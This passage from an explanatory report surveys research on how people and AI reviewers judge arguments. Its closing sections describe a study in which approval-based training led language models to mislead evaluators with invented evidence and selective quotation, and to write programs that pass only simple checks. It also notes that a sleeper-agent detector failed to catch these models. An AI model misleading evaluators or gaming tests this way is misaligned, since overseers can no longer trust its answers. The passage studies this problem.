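| Tasks where "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

(For the rubric, the second row takes every pair of scores that a lawyer gave and counts a tie as half.)

Individual lawyers were less reliable than the top row suggests. When comparing two answers, a lawyer favoured the lower-level one about a third of the time. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task, and if each had an independent 66.9% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling improves the rubric's results much less because its individual scores were barely better than chance.

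The rubrics seem to have failed mainly because they didn't distinguish between the answers. Yang and colleagues compared the points that two answers from different levels earned on the same criterion, and about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In a sample of five rubrics, most of the criteria that matched the six intended qualities were about completeness, but a weaker answer can mention everything it should and still analyse it poorly. Penalties for errors made little difference to the lawyers' rankings.

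### Were the lawyers just choosing the longer answer?

The prompts also changed the length of the answers. The higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have chosen the higher-level one more often than any of the other lawyers did.

Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge pairs they had seen before, after the model had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer. The "excellent" answer was unchanged. Over 300 comparisons, it won 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

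If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, then length added half of the drop, 13.3 percentage points, to the original win rate of the "excellent" answers. They would win 57.0% of comparisons against answers of equal length, keeping about a third of their original lead over 50%. This estimate is rough, and the remaining share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

A win rate of 57.0% is not far above the rubric's 54.2%. The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and longer answers may have earned more rubric points too, so the small gap doesn't show that the methods are equally good. It does make the contrast between 0.908 and 0.150 much less impressive. But the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to change their minds, and the experiment can't distinguish this from a bias towards length.

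Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience favoured the higher level in only 55.7% of their comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length or had a different idea of quality from the one in the prompt. There were only seven of them, so the difference may also be due to chance.

A more basic objection is that the levels were artificial. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real brief might be thorough but unclear, or precise but timid. The prompts may also have left traces of style that a lawyer could notice without following the reasoning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience had judged the variation realistic. Comparing pairs also kept its advantage when the researchers mixed the qualities, but only an AI grader judged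 those mixed answers.

The study is also limited for our purposes because nobody established that the "intermediate" answers contained invalid arguments or that the "excellent" ones did not. The lawyers ranked answers by general quality, which is a different task from finding the step where an argument fails. One answer in a pair would still rank higher even if both relied on the same bad step.

### Reasons a candidate can contest

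Nagl objects to comparisons mainly because a bare preference gives the losing candidate nothing to dispute. German examiners must give a candidate the essential reasons for a grade, and they must reconsider it if the candidate raises substantiated objections. "The other script was better" doesn't count as an essential reason. A preference also depends on the other scripts, so the same script could do well one year and badly the next.

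With criteria, an analyst and a grader can argue about something specific. A rubric for the night-bus memo might include "compares the city with similar cities that added no buses". An analyst who lost points on this item could show the grader the comparison, or argue that those cities were too different to be useful. Other graders could check the point too.

This is a good argument for giving reasons, but it doesn't prove that the reasons must come from a rubric. An examiner can write them after reading the whole script, and under Frankfurt's guide, examiners should write both margin comments and a detailed closing assessment. Under German law, candidates have no right to have every point justified, and examiners may depart from their own point schemes. A grader could also compare two answers and explain the choice criterion by criterion. According to Nagl, nobody has tested that with fixed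 reference answers on legal work.

Comparison seems best suited to ranking many answers when no individual has much at stake. If the grader has to say whether a particular argument is sound, criteria are more useful, provided they cover the reasoning and allow for answers the examiner didn't expect. The JudgmentBench rubrics show that having experts write the criteria isn't enough to ensure this.

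### Judges and jurors

In court, the people assessing an argument often know less about its subject than the person making it. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, US federal judges have had to decide whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear the testimony.

*The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) tested whether judges notice faulty methods. Florida circuit judges read about an expert's study in a case about a hostile workplace and said whether they would admit it as evidence. Some read about a sound version. Others read about a version with no control group, one with a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or one in which the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the outcome. The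 judges were about as willing to admit the flawed versions as the sound one.

Jurors did a little better in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009), by McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez. They gave 248 people eligible for jury service a simulated child abuse case in which a defence expert described his own study of witness memory. The study was either sound or had one of the same three kinds of flaw. Participants rated it lower than the sound version only when the control group was missing. Even that flaw did not change how credible they found the child or how well they thought the police had conducted the interview.

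A missing control group may be easier to notice because a reader only has to ask what the result was compared with. To spot a confound, the reader has to think of another explanation and check whether the study rules it out. Both experiments used psychological evidence, so judges and jurors might do better or worse with other kinds.

Opposing lawyers can point out such flaws in cross-examination and call their own expert, but a council that receives the night-bus memo will often have neither safeguard. McAuliff and colleagues argue that researchers should test how well these safeguards work.

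## How are errors in policy analysis found?

A policy analyst estimates what will happen if a government adopts a measure, and usually recommends for or against it. Events alone seldom prove an analyst wrong. When someone finds an error, it is often an outsider who has obtained the data, repeated the calculation or looked up a source.

Outcomes that could reveal errors in a policy analysis come late, if anyone measures them at all. *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig, 2016) describes how researchers at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, scored the analyses behind 130 major regulations that US agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013. They checked 108 of these analyses for a plan to measure the regulation's effects afterwards and found only one that was reasonably complete.

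Even with good measurements, nobody observes what would have happened under the policy the government rejected. If unemployment rises after a tax cut, it might have risen further without the cut.

Analysts also mix forecasts with values. Two officials may agree that a lower speed limit would save three lives a year and add a million hours of driving, but still disagree about whether to adopt it. A grader who dislikes a recommendation therefore has to determine whether the analyst made a mistake or only has different priorities.

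### Checking an analysis step by step

The analyst begins with a baseline, a forecast of what will happen without the measure. A grader can compare it with past records or trends in similar places, and this comparison reveals the error in the night-bus memo. Ellig describes a baseline that fails such a check. When the US Department of Agriculture decided to inspect catfish plants, its analysts predicted that inspections would prevent more salmonella illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish. They had assumed that catfish carry salmonella as often as chickens do. A risk assessment for the same regulation had noted only one outbreak in 20 years that catfish might have caused.

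The next step is to check the causal estimate, which is how much the measure will change the baseline. The best evidence is a trial or a comparison with places that have already adopted the measure. In 2011 the US Department of Justice proposed standards to reduce rape in prisons that relied heavily on practices an advisory commission had recommended. According to Ellig, the commission offered little or no evidence that these practices had reduced rape in the prisons that used them. A grader can notice this lack of evidence without knowing whether the standards would work.

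In the valuation, the analyst converts the effects into money or some other common unit. Anyone can check the arithmetic and compare the prices with those that other agencies use, but data alone cannot settle how much a prevented illness should count against higher costs for farmers. The estimates can also be too imprecise to show whether the benefits exceed the costs. The Food and Drug Administration valued the benefits of a 2015 rule on animal food at between $10.1 million and $138.8 million a year. If the rule had cost $50 million a year, the result could have been anywhere from a net loss of about $40 million to a net gain of about $89 million.

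A recommendation can be wrong even if every earlier figure is right, because the analyst may have overlooked a better option. Ellig argues that the agency could have limited its rule to pet food, where the evidence of harm was, or encouraged people to wash their hands after feeding their animals. A grader has to think of the missing option to find this kind of error. Ellig chose these examples to criticise the agencies, which might defend their choices.

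### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which compared economic growth in 20 advanced economies at different levels of public debt. They reported that average growth between 1946 and 2009 was about 3–4% a year in countries with debts below 90% of GDP and −0.1% in those with higher debts. Politicians who favoured cutting public spending often cited the paper. The budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013 contained no other evidence on the effects of high debt.

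Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, repeatedly failed to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's results. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), his professor Robert Pollin first assumed that Herndon must be wrong because the authors were so eminent, and took about a month to change his mind.

Reinhart and Rogoff had put data for each country online, but had not specified which series, years and methods they had used. In April 2013 they sent Herndon their working spreadsheet. Eleven days later he, Michael Ash and Pollin posted a critique. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, trace the −0.1% mainly to three causes:

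- **A spreadsheet error.** A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49. It left out the first five countries in the alphabet, three of which (Australia, Belgium and Canada) had had debts above 90%.
- **Excluded years.** Reinhart and Rogoff left out the early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which had high debts and were mostly growing. They kept those years for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of the four.
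- **Weighting.** They averaged each country's years first and then averaged the countries. Britain's 19 years of high debt therefore counted as much as the one year they had kept for New Zealand, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%.

Herndon and colleagues calculated how each cause, alone and in combination, affected average growth in countries with debts above 90% of GDP:

| Calculation | Average growth |
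|---|---|
| All data, every year counting equally | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Weighting by country only | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Spreadsheet error and weighting | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and weighting | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and a small copying error | −0.1% |

Each cause alone lowers the average by 0.3 percentage points, but together they lower it by 2.2. Most of the extra effect comes from New Zealand, which grew by an average of 2.6% over its five years of high debt. The exclusions removed four of those years and left only the one with growth of −7.6%, and the weighting made that year count for an eighth of the average. If New Zealand had entered the average at 2.6%, the table's figure of 0.3% would have been 1.6%.

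The World Economic Forum's guide attributes the negative figure to the Excel error. But correcting only that error would have restored Belgium to the data and raised the average from −0.1% to 0.3%, which would still have looked like a collapse in growth.

The wrong row range and the copying error are clearly mistakes, and Reinhart and Rogoff have acknowledged their spreadsheet errors. The weighting is more debatable. Herndon and colleagues call it inappropriate, but they accept that one year's growth tends to resemble the next, so Britain's 19 years perhaps should not count 19 times as much as a single year.

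The exclusions are harder to defend because Reinhart and Rogoff neither mentioned them nor applied them to every country. Someone could reasonably drop the years just after the war for all countries, but when Herndon and colleagues did this by starting the data in 1950, average growth with debt above 90% of GDP was 2.1%, almost the same as in the full data.

The corrected figures still show slower growth in countries with debts above 90% of GDP, at 2.2% compared with 3.2% for countries with debts of 60–90%. Herndon and colleagues consider this difference modest, but after ten years it would leave an economy about 9% smaller. They found no such gap for 2000–2009, although only four countries had debts above 90% in that decade. Reinhart and Rogoff have since agreed that there is no clear threshold at which growth drops sharply.

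Neither paper settles whether debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt, which can happen because governments collect less tax and spend more in a recession. A third factor can also cause both. In 1946, the United States had high debt because of the war, and its economy shrank because the war had ended. A referee could have raised these objections from the published paper alone, but would have needed the spreadsheet to see the wrong row range and other records to learn that data for the missing years existed.

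### One dataset and 73 teams

Reinhart and Rogoff could have avoided every mechanical error and still reported anything from 0.3% to 2.2%, depending on their exclusions and weighting. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) studied how much such choices matter in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care, and gave every team the same surveys and immigration figures from 31 countries. Everyone who finished would be a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to be published.

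The teams' 1,253 usable statistical models produced very different estimates. Slightly more than half showed no statistically significant effect, about a quarter showed that immigration reduced support, and 16.9% showed that it increased support. Some teams drew two conclusions, making 89 in total. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with these data in 12. Two conclusions picked at random would differ about 55% of the time.

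Some of this disagreement may be about words, because the teams decided for themselves what counted as rejection, and many used it for inconclusive results. Their estimates also varied, and those do not depend on how a team defined rejection. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common decisions, such as which countries to include, and measured the researchers' expertise and views on immigration, but these factors together left 95.2% of the variance in the estimates unexplained.

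That figure includes differences between models that the same team ran. 82.4% of the differences between teams remained unexplained. Because only 71 teams reported numbers, Breznau and colleagues also couldn't test many combinations of decisions, so they may have missed some ordinary causes.

The organisers reran every team's code, and some teams had to change their results because of coding mistakes. Rerunning code, like examining Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, exposes mistakes in how an analysis was carried out, but most of the variation between the teams' results remained after these corrections.

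A referee normally sees one analysis, which may contain no mistakes and still reach a conclusion that most other competent researchers would not have reached. Checking it more carefully will not reveal this, but the referee can ask for the results under other reasonable choices of method, or for proof that the authors settled on their method before seeing the results. The usual margin of error doesn't help much because it covers chance variation in the data but not the analyst's choices. Breznau and colleagues caution that their study covers one question and one kind of data, and that experiments may leave researchers fewer choices.

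### How governments score their own analyses

Many governments require an impact assessment, which sets out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed regulation, and some have official graders for these assessments. In the UK, the Regulatory Policy Committee scrutinises them. *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) reports that the committee rated 70% of 122 documents fit for purpose when departments first submitted them. Half of the Home Office's first submissions failed, compared with one in seven of the Department for Transport's.

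After departments responded to the committee's criticisms, 95% passed. This shows that they could fix the problems the committee named, but not that the committee named every serious problem. The committee also rates plans for monitoring a regulation's effects, but a weak plan does not affect the overall result. A department can therefore pass without a good way to check later whether its forecast was right.

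The Mercatus researchers used a more detailed scale, on which two trained evaluators scored each US assessment from 0 to 5 on several criteria, including how well it demonstrated the problem and estimated the costs. The average for quality of analysis was 10.7 out of 20. Only 17 of the 130 assessments gave reasonably thorough evidence for their account of what caused the problem, and 62 gave little or none. Ellig explains that the scores measure how complete an analysis is and do not assess the underlying science. A thorough assessment built on an unreliable study could score well.

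The Mercatus Center's *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Regulatory Report Card* reports how well evaluators agreed on 1,332 pairs of scores. Before discussion, the two evaluators gave identical scores 39% of the time and differed by two points or more 22% of the time. The paper gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.45, but its table yields that value only if near misses earn partial credit. If only identical scores count, the evaluators would agree 18% of the time by chance, and kappa is (0.39 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or about 0.26. After discussion, kappa was 1 because the procedure required the two evaluators to agree on a score.

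Falling scores are also difficult to interpret. According to the Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026), 41% of assessments were acceptable in 2025, compared with about 60% in recent years. The analyses may have become worse, or the council may have become stricter or received harder cases.

These figures don't show what share of errors graders find. No one appears to have planted errors in policy analyses and published a count of how many the graders found, as medical editors did with referees. We therefore don't know whether graders who rate an analysis fit for purpose would have caught most serious errors or only a few.

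### Fabricated references

Some errors in government reports can be found without statistics. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the department's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and Paoli (2025) puts the cost at $290,000. In August a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found false references in the report.

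Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations list errors in a Deloitte report. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, and cited an article by another academic that nobody could find. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney. According to a journalist's enquiry, Deloitte used this article to support advice on software design, although Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare payments. Paoli adds that the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

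In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte explained that its staff had given AI tools the complete source list and draft citations and asked the tools to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In a later apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.

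Deloitte corrected the references and the summary of the court case, and stood by all its findings and recommendations. It may be right about the findings, since much of the work was an inspection of computer code, which does not depend on legal scholarship. But where the argument relied on a book that doesn't exist, readers need to know what other evidence supports it.

Anyone could have found that the books did not exist by searching a library catalogue, but neither Deloitte nor the department found this before publication. Once someone had corrected the title, the faulty citation of Carney's article would have been as hard to spot as the citation of an irrelevant study in the night-bus memo.

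Other governments have had similar problems. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how a health report for a Canadian province attributed fake studies to real researchers. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases from around the world.

### Human and AI evaluations of policy research

The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research on economics and policy, is testing whether AI can do some of this work. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes the plan to compare the experts' reviews with a language model's reviews under the same criteria. An expert evaluation of one paper costs about $1,700, and the organisers think reliable AI reviews could reduce this to about $400.

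The Unjournal's *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* reports preliminary results for 55 papers. Ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro correlated with human ratings at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the criterion. This may not be far below the agreement between two people. In the American study of law exams, the expected correlation between two contracts professors' grades was about 0.58.

Similar ratings do not show that the model noticed the same flaws, so the organisers also compared the written criticisms on a few papers. They asked GPT-5 Pro to judge how many of the experts' main criticisms an AI review had covered. For a study of expert forecasts, it reported 88%, but the organisers checked and found that one match, which GPT-5 Pro had scored at 90%, was wrong. The experts had found an error in converting units, while the AI review had complained about the wording of a question, which the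 study had already acknowledged as a problem.

Something similar happened with a paper on forest regeneration. The experts' most important criticism was that the authors had trained their predictive model on data from the period it was supposed to predict, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. The AI review seems to have missed this and raised a more general doubt about whether the results would hold elsewhere. GPT-5 Pro counted that as a 75% match. The experts placed the paper at the 50th percentile of research quality, and the AI reviewer at the 87th.

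These are only two examples, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. The Unjournal plans to have people check the matches. It also acknowledges that its experts can be wrong and that nobody has yet checked whether the many additional problems raised in the AI reviews are real.

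## Why do flawed arguments convince people?

Readers often accept a flawed argument for reasons unrelated to its logic. They may already believe the conclusion, find the technical language impressive or trust the author. Psychologists have measured each of these effects. These effects matter more now that developers train language models on human approval, because this training rewards whatever wins approval, even when it misleads readers.

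### Believable conclusions

Suppose that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. Then some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones can't be. But we can't conclude that some addictive things are not cigarettes, since the premises could be true even if cigarettes were the only addictive things. Yet most people believe the second conclusion and doubt the first.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used syllogisms like these, which draw a conclusion from two premises about how three categories overlap. They gave 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic four short passages written like news articles, each with two premises among other sentences. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and decide whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. Another 64 students took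 part in a second experiment and 32 in a third. The table shows how often they accepted each kind of conclusion:

| Conclusion | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid but unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid but believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. The later results were less extreme, but in all three experiments students accepted believable conclusions that didn't follow more often than unbelievable ones that did.

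One group in the second experiment saw only the premises and showed the same bias, so the passages did not cause it. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed twice that students should answer yes only if the conclusion followed logically. The students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid but believable conclusions, so the bias did not come simply from misunderstanding the task.

Evans and colleagues also recorded students' explanations. In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers. Of these, 29 accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of those 29 mentioned both premises. Only one of the 19 who rejected the conclusion mentioned both premises. This suggests that the students who answered correctly had worked from the premises, although some may have made up their reasons afterwards.

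Someone who reasons carefully about one argument may still rely on belief when judging the next. In the third experiment, each student saw two valid but unbelievable conclusions, and those who accepted one were hardly more likely to accept the other (9 of 16, compared with 8 of 16).

Evans and colleagues suggested that people might check an argument only when they dislike its conclusion. In their first experiment, students seemed to reason better about unbelievable conclusions, accepting 46% of the valid ones and 8% of the invalid ones. They accepted valid and invalid conclusions at the same rate when the conclusions were believable.

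But Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, argue that comparing acceptance rates in this way is misleading. A person who accepts nearly every argument will accept good and bad ones at similar rates, even if they can partly tell them apart. The researchers reanalysed 22 studies in which 993 people had also rated their confidence. These ratings make it possible to measure how lenient people are separately from how well they distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. Overall, a believable conclusion made people more lenient but did not generally make them worse at telling the two apart, though this varied with people's reasoning ability.

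If that is right, a grader who agrees with a conclusion will approve more bad arguments for it, and one who disagrees will reject more good ones. Similar leniency may explain why the orthopaedic referees found fewer planted errors in a paper with a positive result.

Relying on prior beliefs is often sensible. A doctor who reads that sugar pills cure cancer should suspect a mistake even before finding one. Trippas and colleagues accept this, but point out that relying on prior beliefs can do harm where the form of the argument matters, for example in court. An official who believes night buses make streets safer may be right, but the council still needs to know whether the evidence supports the memo's figure of 36 fewer assaults.

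### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues tested whether irrelevant science makes a poor explanation more satisfying. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes that study and reports two new ones.

One of the 18 findings that participants read about was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one was that they make more mistakes about other people's knowledge than about their own, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans had traced the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. This detail adds nothing to either explanation, since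 some part of the brain must be involved whatever causes the mistake.

Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not the experts'. It lowered the experts' ratings of the good ones.

Another well-known result from 2008 did not hold up. McCabe and Castel had reported that readers agreed more with a news article on brain scans as lie detectors when it came with a picture of a brain. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the picture raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the original study, and the true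 effect could have been zero.

The same team then repeated Weisberg's experiment five times and found that irrelevant neuroscience in the text still raised ratings of bad explanations, by about 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. Michael and colleagues suggest that the picture may have added little because the article already contained neuroscience.

Väth and colleagues asked 430 people, from school leavers to neuroscience professors, to rate explanations of both kinds. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Unlike the original team, they found no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones, but they had planned to recruit 1,000 people, so they could have missed a difference. Irrelevant neuroscience may make any explanation more attractive to non-experts, which would still help some bad ones convince people.

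Participants also distinguished poorly between good and bad explanations. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the good ones 0.89 on average and the bad ones, which explained nothing, 0.20. Some experts gave bad explanations a 2 or 3.

The other study by Väth and colleagues, a classroom exercise with 887 biology and biochemistry students, had a different pattern of results. Each student rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2, and hardly changed the bad one's. Because all the explanations were of the same finding, the result may be due more to that item than to neuroscience.

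The overall effect on laypeople is real but mild, according to a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that Väth and colleagues cite. It is stronger when people rate how satisfying an explanation is than when they judge how convincing it is or reach a verdict as mock jurors. A reader can therefore find an explanation more satisfying without being much more likely to act on it.

Other additions have similar effects. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* that length and neuroscience each separately made explanations more satisfying. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred explanations that named more causes or gave the phenomenon an empty label. A writer or a language model can add any of these without improving the argument.

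### Human and AI authors

Readers' judgments can also depend on who they think wrote a text. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people in the United States rated the logic of comments on news articles. Each person read 32 comments, half of which contained a fallacy. One commenter, for example, argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people there should stick to the tradition.

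Nahar and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups. Four groups saw a label naming the author as a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and the fifth saw no label. In fact, people had written all the comments with some help from AI. The average ratings of the fallacious comments, on a five-point scale, were:

| Label | Rating of fallacious comments |
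|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy scored about 3.84, and the label made little difference to their scores. So people who thought they were reading a human's work rated sound comments only about half a point higher than fallacious ones, compared with about 1.4 points higher for people who saw no label. They also spent about three minutes less on the task, but were no less confident in their ratings.

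Labelling comments as human-written made readers less critical of them, possibly because readers assumed that a person had thought the argument through. Readers were about as critical of comments labelled as AI-written as they were of unlabelled ones, so prejudice against AI doesn't explain the difference well.

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three AI models, and found no significant differences between labels in the models' ratings of the comments' logic. But all three models separated sound from fallacious comments less well than people who saw no label. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, a slightly smaller gap than those people's. The gaps for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about 0.7 points.

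The effect on people is surprisingly large for such a short label, so another team should try to reproduce it. The comments were also brief, and experts disagree about which ones in this collection are fallacious. Outside an experiment, the author's identity can be useful evidence. Robert Pollin had some reason to trust Reinhart and Rogoff over his own student, even though the student was right.

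### How training on approval rewards persuasion

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and use the predictions as the reward. If people approve some wrong answers because of how the answers are written, the second model can learn to reward that kind of writing.

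Suppose a model gets half of its answers right and cannot improve. If it writes plainly, people approve 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 50% overall. If it writes confidently and adds quotations, they approve 80% and 65%, or 72.5% overall. Training on people's approval will therefore make the confident style more common, even if the model has no intent to mislead. Approval of wrong answers will rise from 40% to 65%, while accuracy stays the same.

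Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice, and describe their work as the first systematic study of the problem. In earlier experiments, researchers had deliberately told models to deceive people or trained them with rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues used ordinary training methods and distinguished three rewards:

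- **The true reward** is whether the answer is correct.
- **The human reward** is whether a person with limited time judges it correct.
- **The training reward** is a cheap automatic substitute for the human one, and the only one of the three used to train the model.

The first task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, chose an answer and argued for it.

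They trained the model separately with two rewards. One imitated the verdicts of people who had judged such arguments without a time limit. The other came from Chatbot Arena, a website whose users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

The second task was programming, with another 7-billion-parameter model. A pilot study had shown that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the model was rewarded in training if its program passed the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63).

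Wen and colleagues then had people judge the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. For the reading task, they hired 35 native English speakers, after dropping candidates who did badly in practice. These evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

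| | Reading, reward from untimed evaluators | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' overall error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approvals | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The proportion of correct answers barely changed. Wen and colleagues measured false approvals only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions does not explain the increase. After training with the first reading reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

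Approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, whereas approving a right answer raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. We can therefore estimate the extra approvals of wrong answers as half the sum of the increases in the two rates, assuming the share of right answers stayed exactly the same. This gives 10.8, 8.4 and 14.4 percentage points in the three columns. On the same assumption, approvals of right answers fell by 4.8 points in the first column, rose by 1.0 in the second and hardly changed in the third. Nearly all of the apparent improvement thus came from approvals of wrong answers.

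Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators cannot explain these results. The evaluators weren't trying less hard either. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

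### What the trained models did

The reading model invented evidence even before training, but what it invented was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its inventions were more convincing. In one case, the model had to say what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. It wrongly answered that publishers would receive more money, and supported this with what looked like quotations from economic studies. An evaluator approved the answer and mentioned the statistics. Wen and colleagues classify the evidence as invented. Even if it had been genuine, it would not have supported the answer, because it concerned the benefit to national economies and not publishers' income. Like the mention of the frontal lobe in the explanation of the curse of knowledge, it made a weak argument look scientific.

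The model also quoted selectively. Asked whether the Belphins in a science-fiction story were robots or aliens, it wrongly chose aliens and quoted a line about their coming from beyond the stars. The line fits both answers, since robots can also come from another planet, but an evaluator thought it provided the necessary evidence.

Before training, the model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and their mistakes about cause and effect were less obvious. Both changes removed clues that an answer was wrong, though they would normally count as improvements in writing.

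The trained programming model wrote programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests and failed many others. One passed every test an evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator could find its error because the program was clearly structured. The trained model's wrong programs tended to have more complicated structures, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

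### Rewarding correctness

To test whether the reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues retrained the models, rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed all the tests. Evaluators judged a sample of 160 questions. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than with the other rewards. The misleading arguments therefore seem to come from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning in general.

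However, this training did not teach the reading model to argue well. It rewarded the model for choosing the right answer, regardless of the argument it gave, and the model's arguments often left evaluators unsure. For a legal opinion or policy memo, developers usually have no answer key on which to base such a reward.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that other researchers had built to catch deliberate deception by examining a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3%, on a measure where 50% is chance, when tested on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. It did little better than chance on the models trained for approval.

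One possible reason is that a sleeper agent has to switch between two ways of behaving, and the detector may pick up the switch. A model that has learned a persuasive style can use it for both right and wrong answers, and may have no internal sign of which answers are wrong. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it shows that a detector's success against planted deception is weak evidence that it will work on misleading arguments that arise by accident.

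### How far the results apply

The three-minute limit is the most obvious weakness. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words and takes around 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators could read perhaps a fifth of it and had to rely on the model's argument for the rest. A referee or judge with more time could check the quotations and might be fooled less often.

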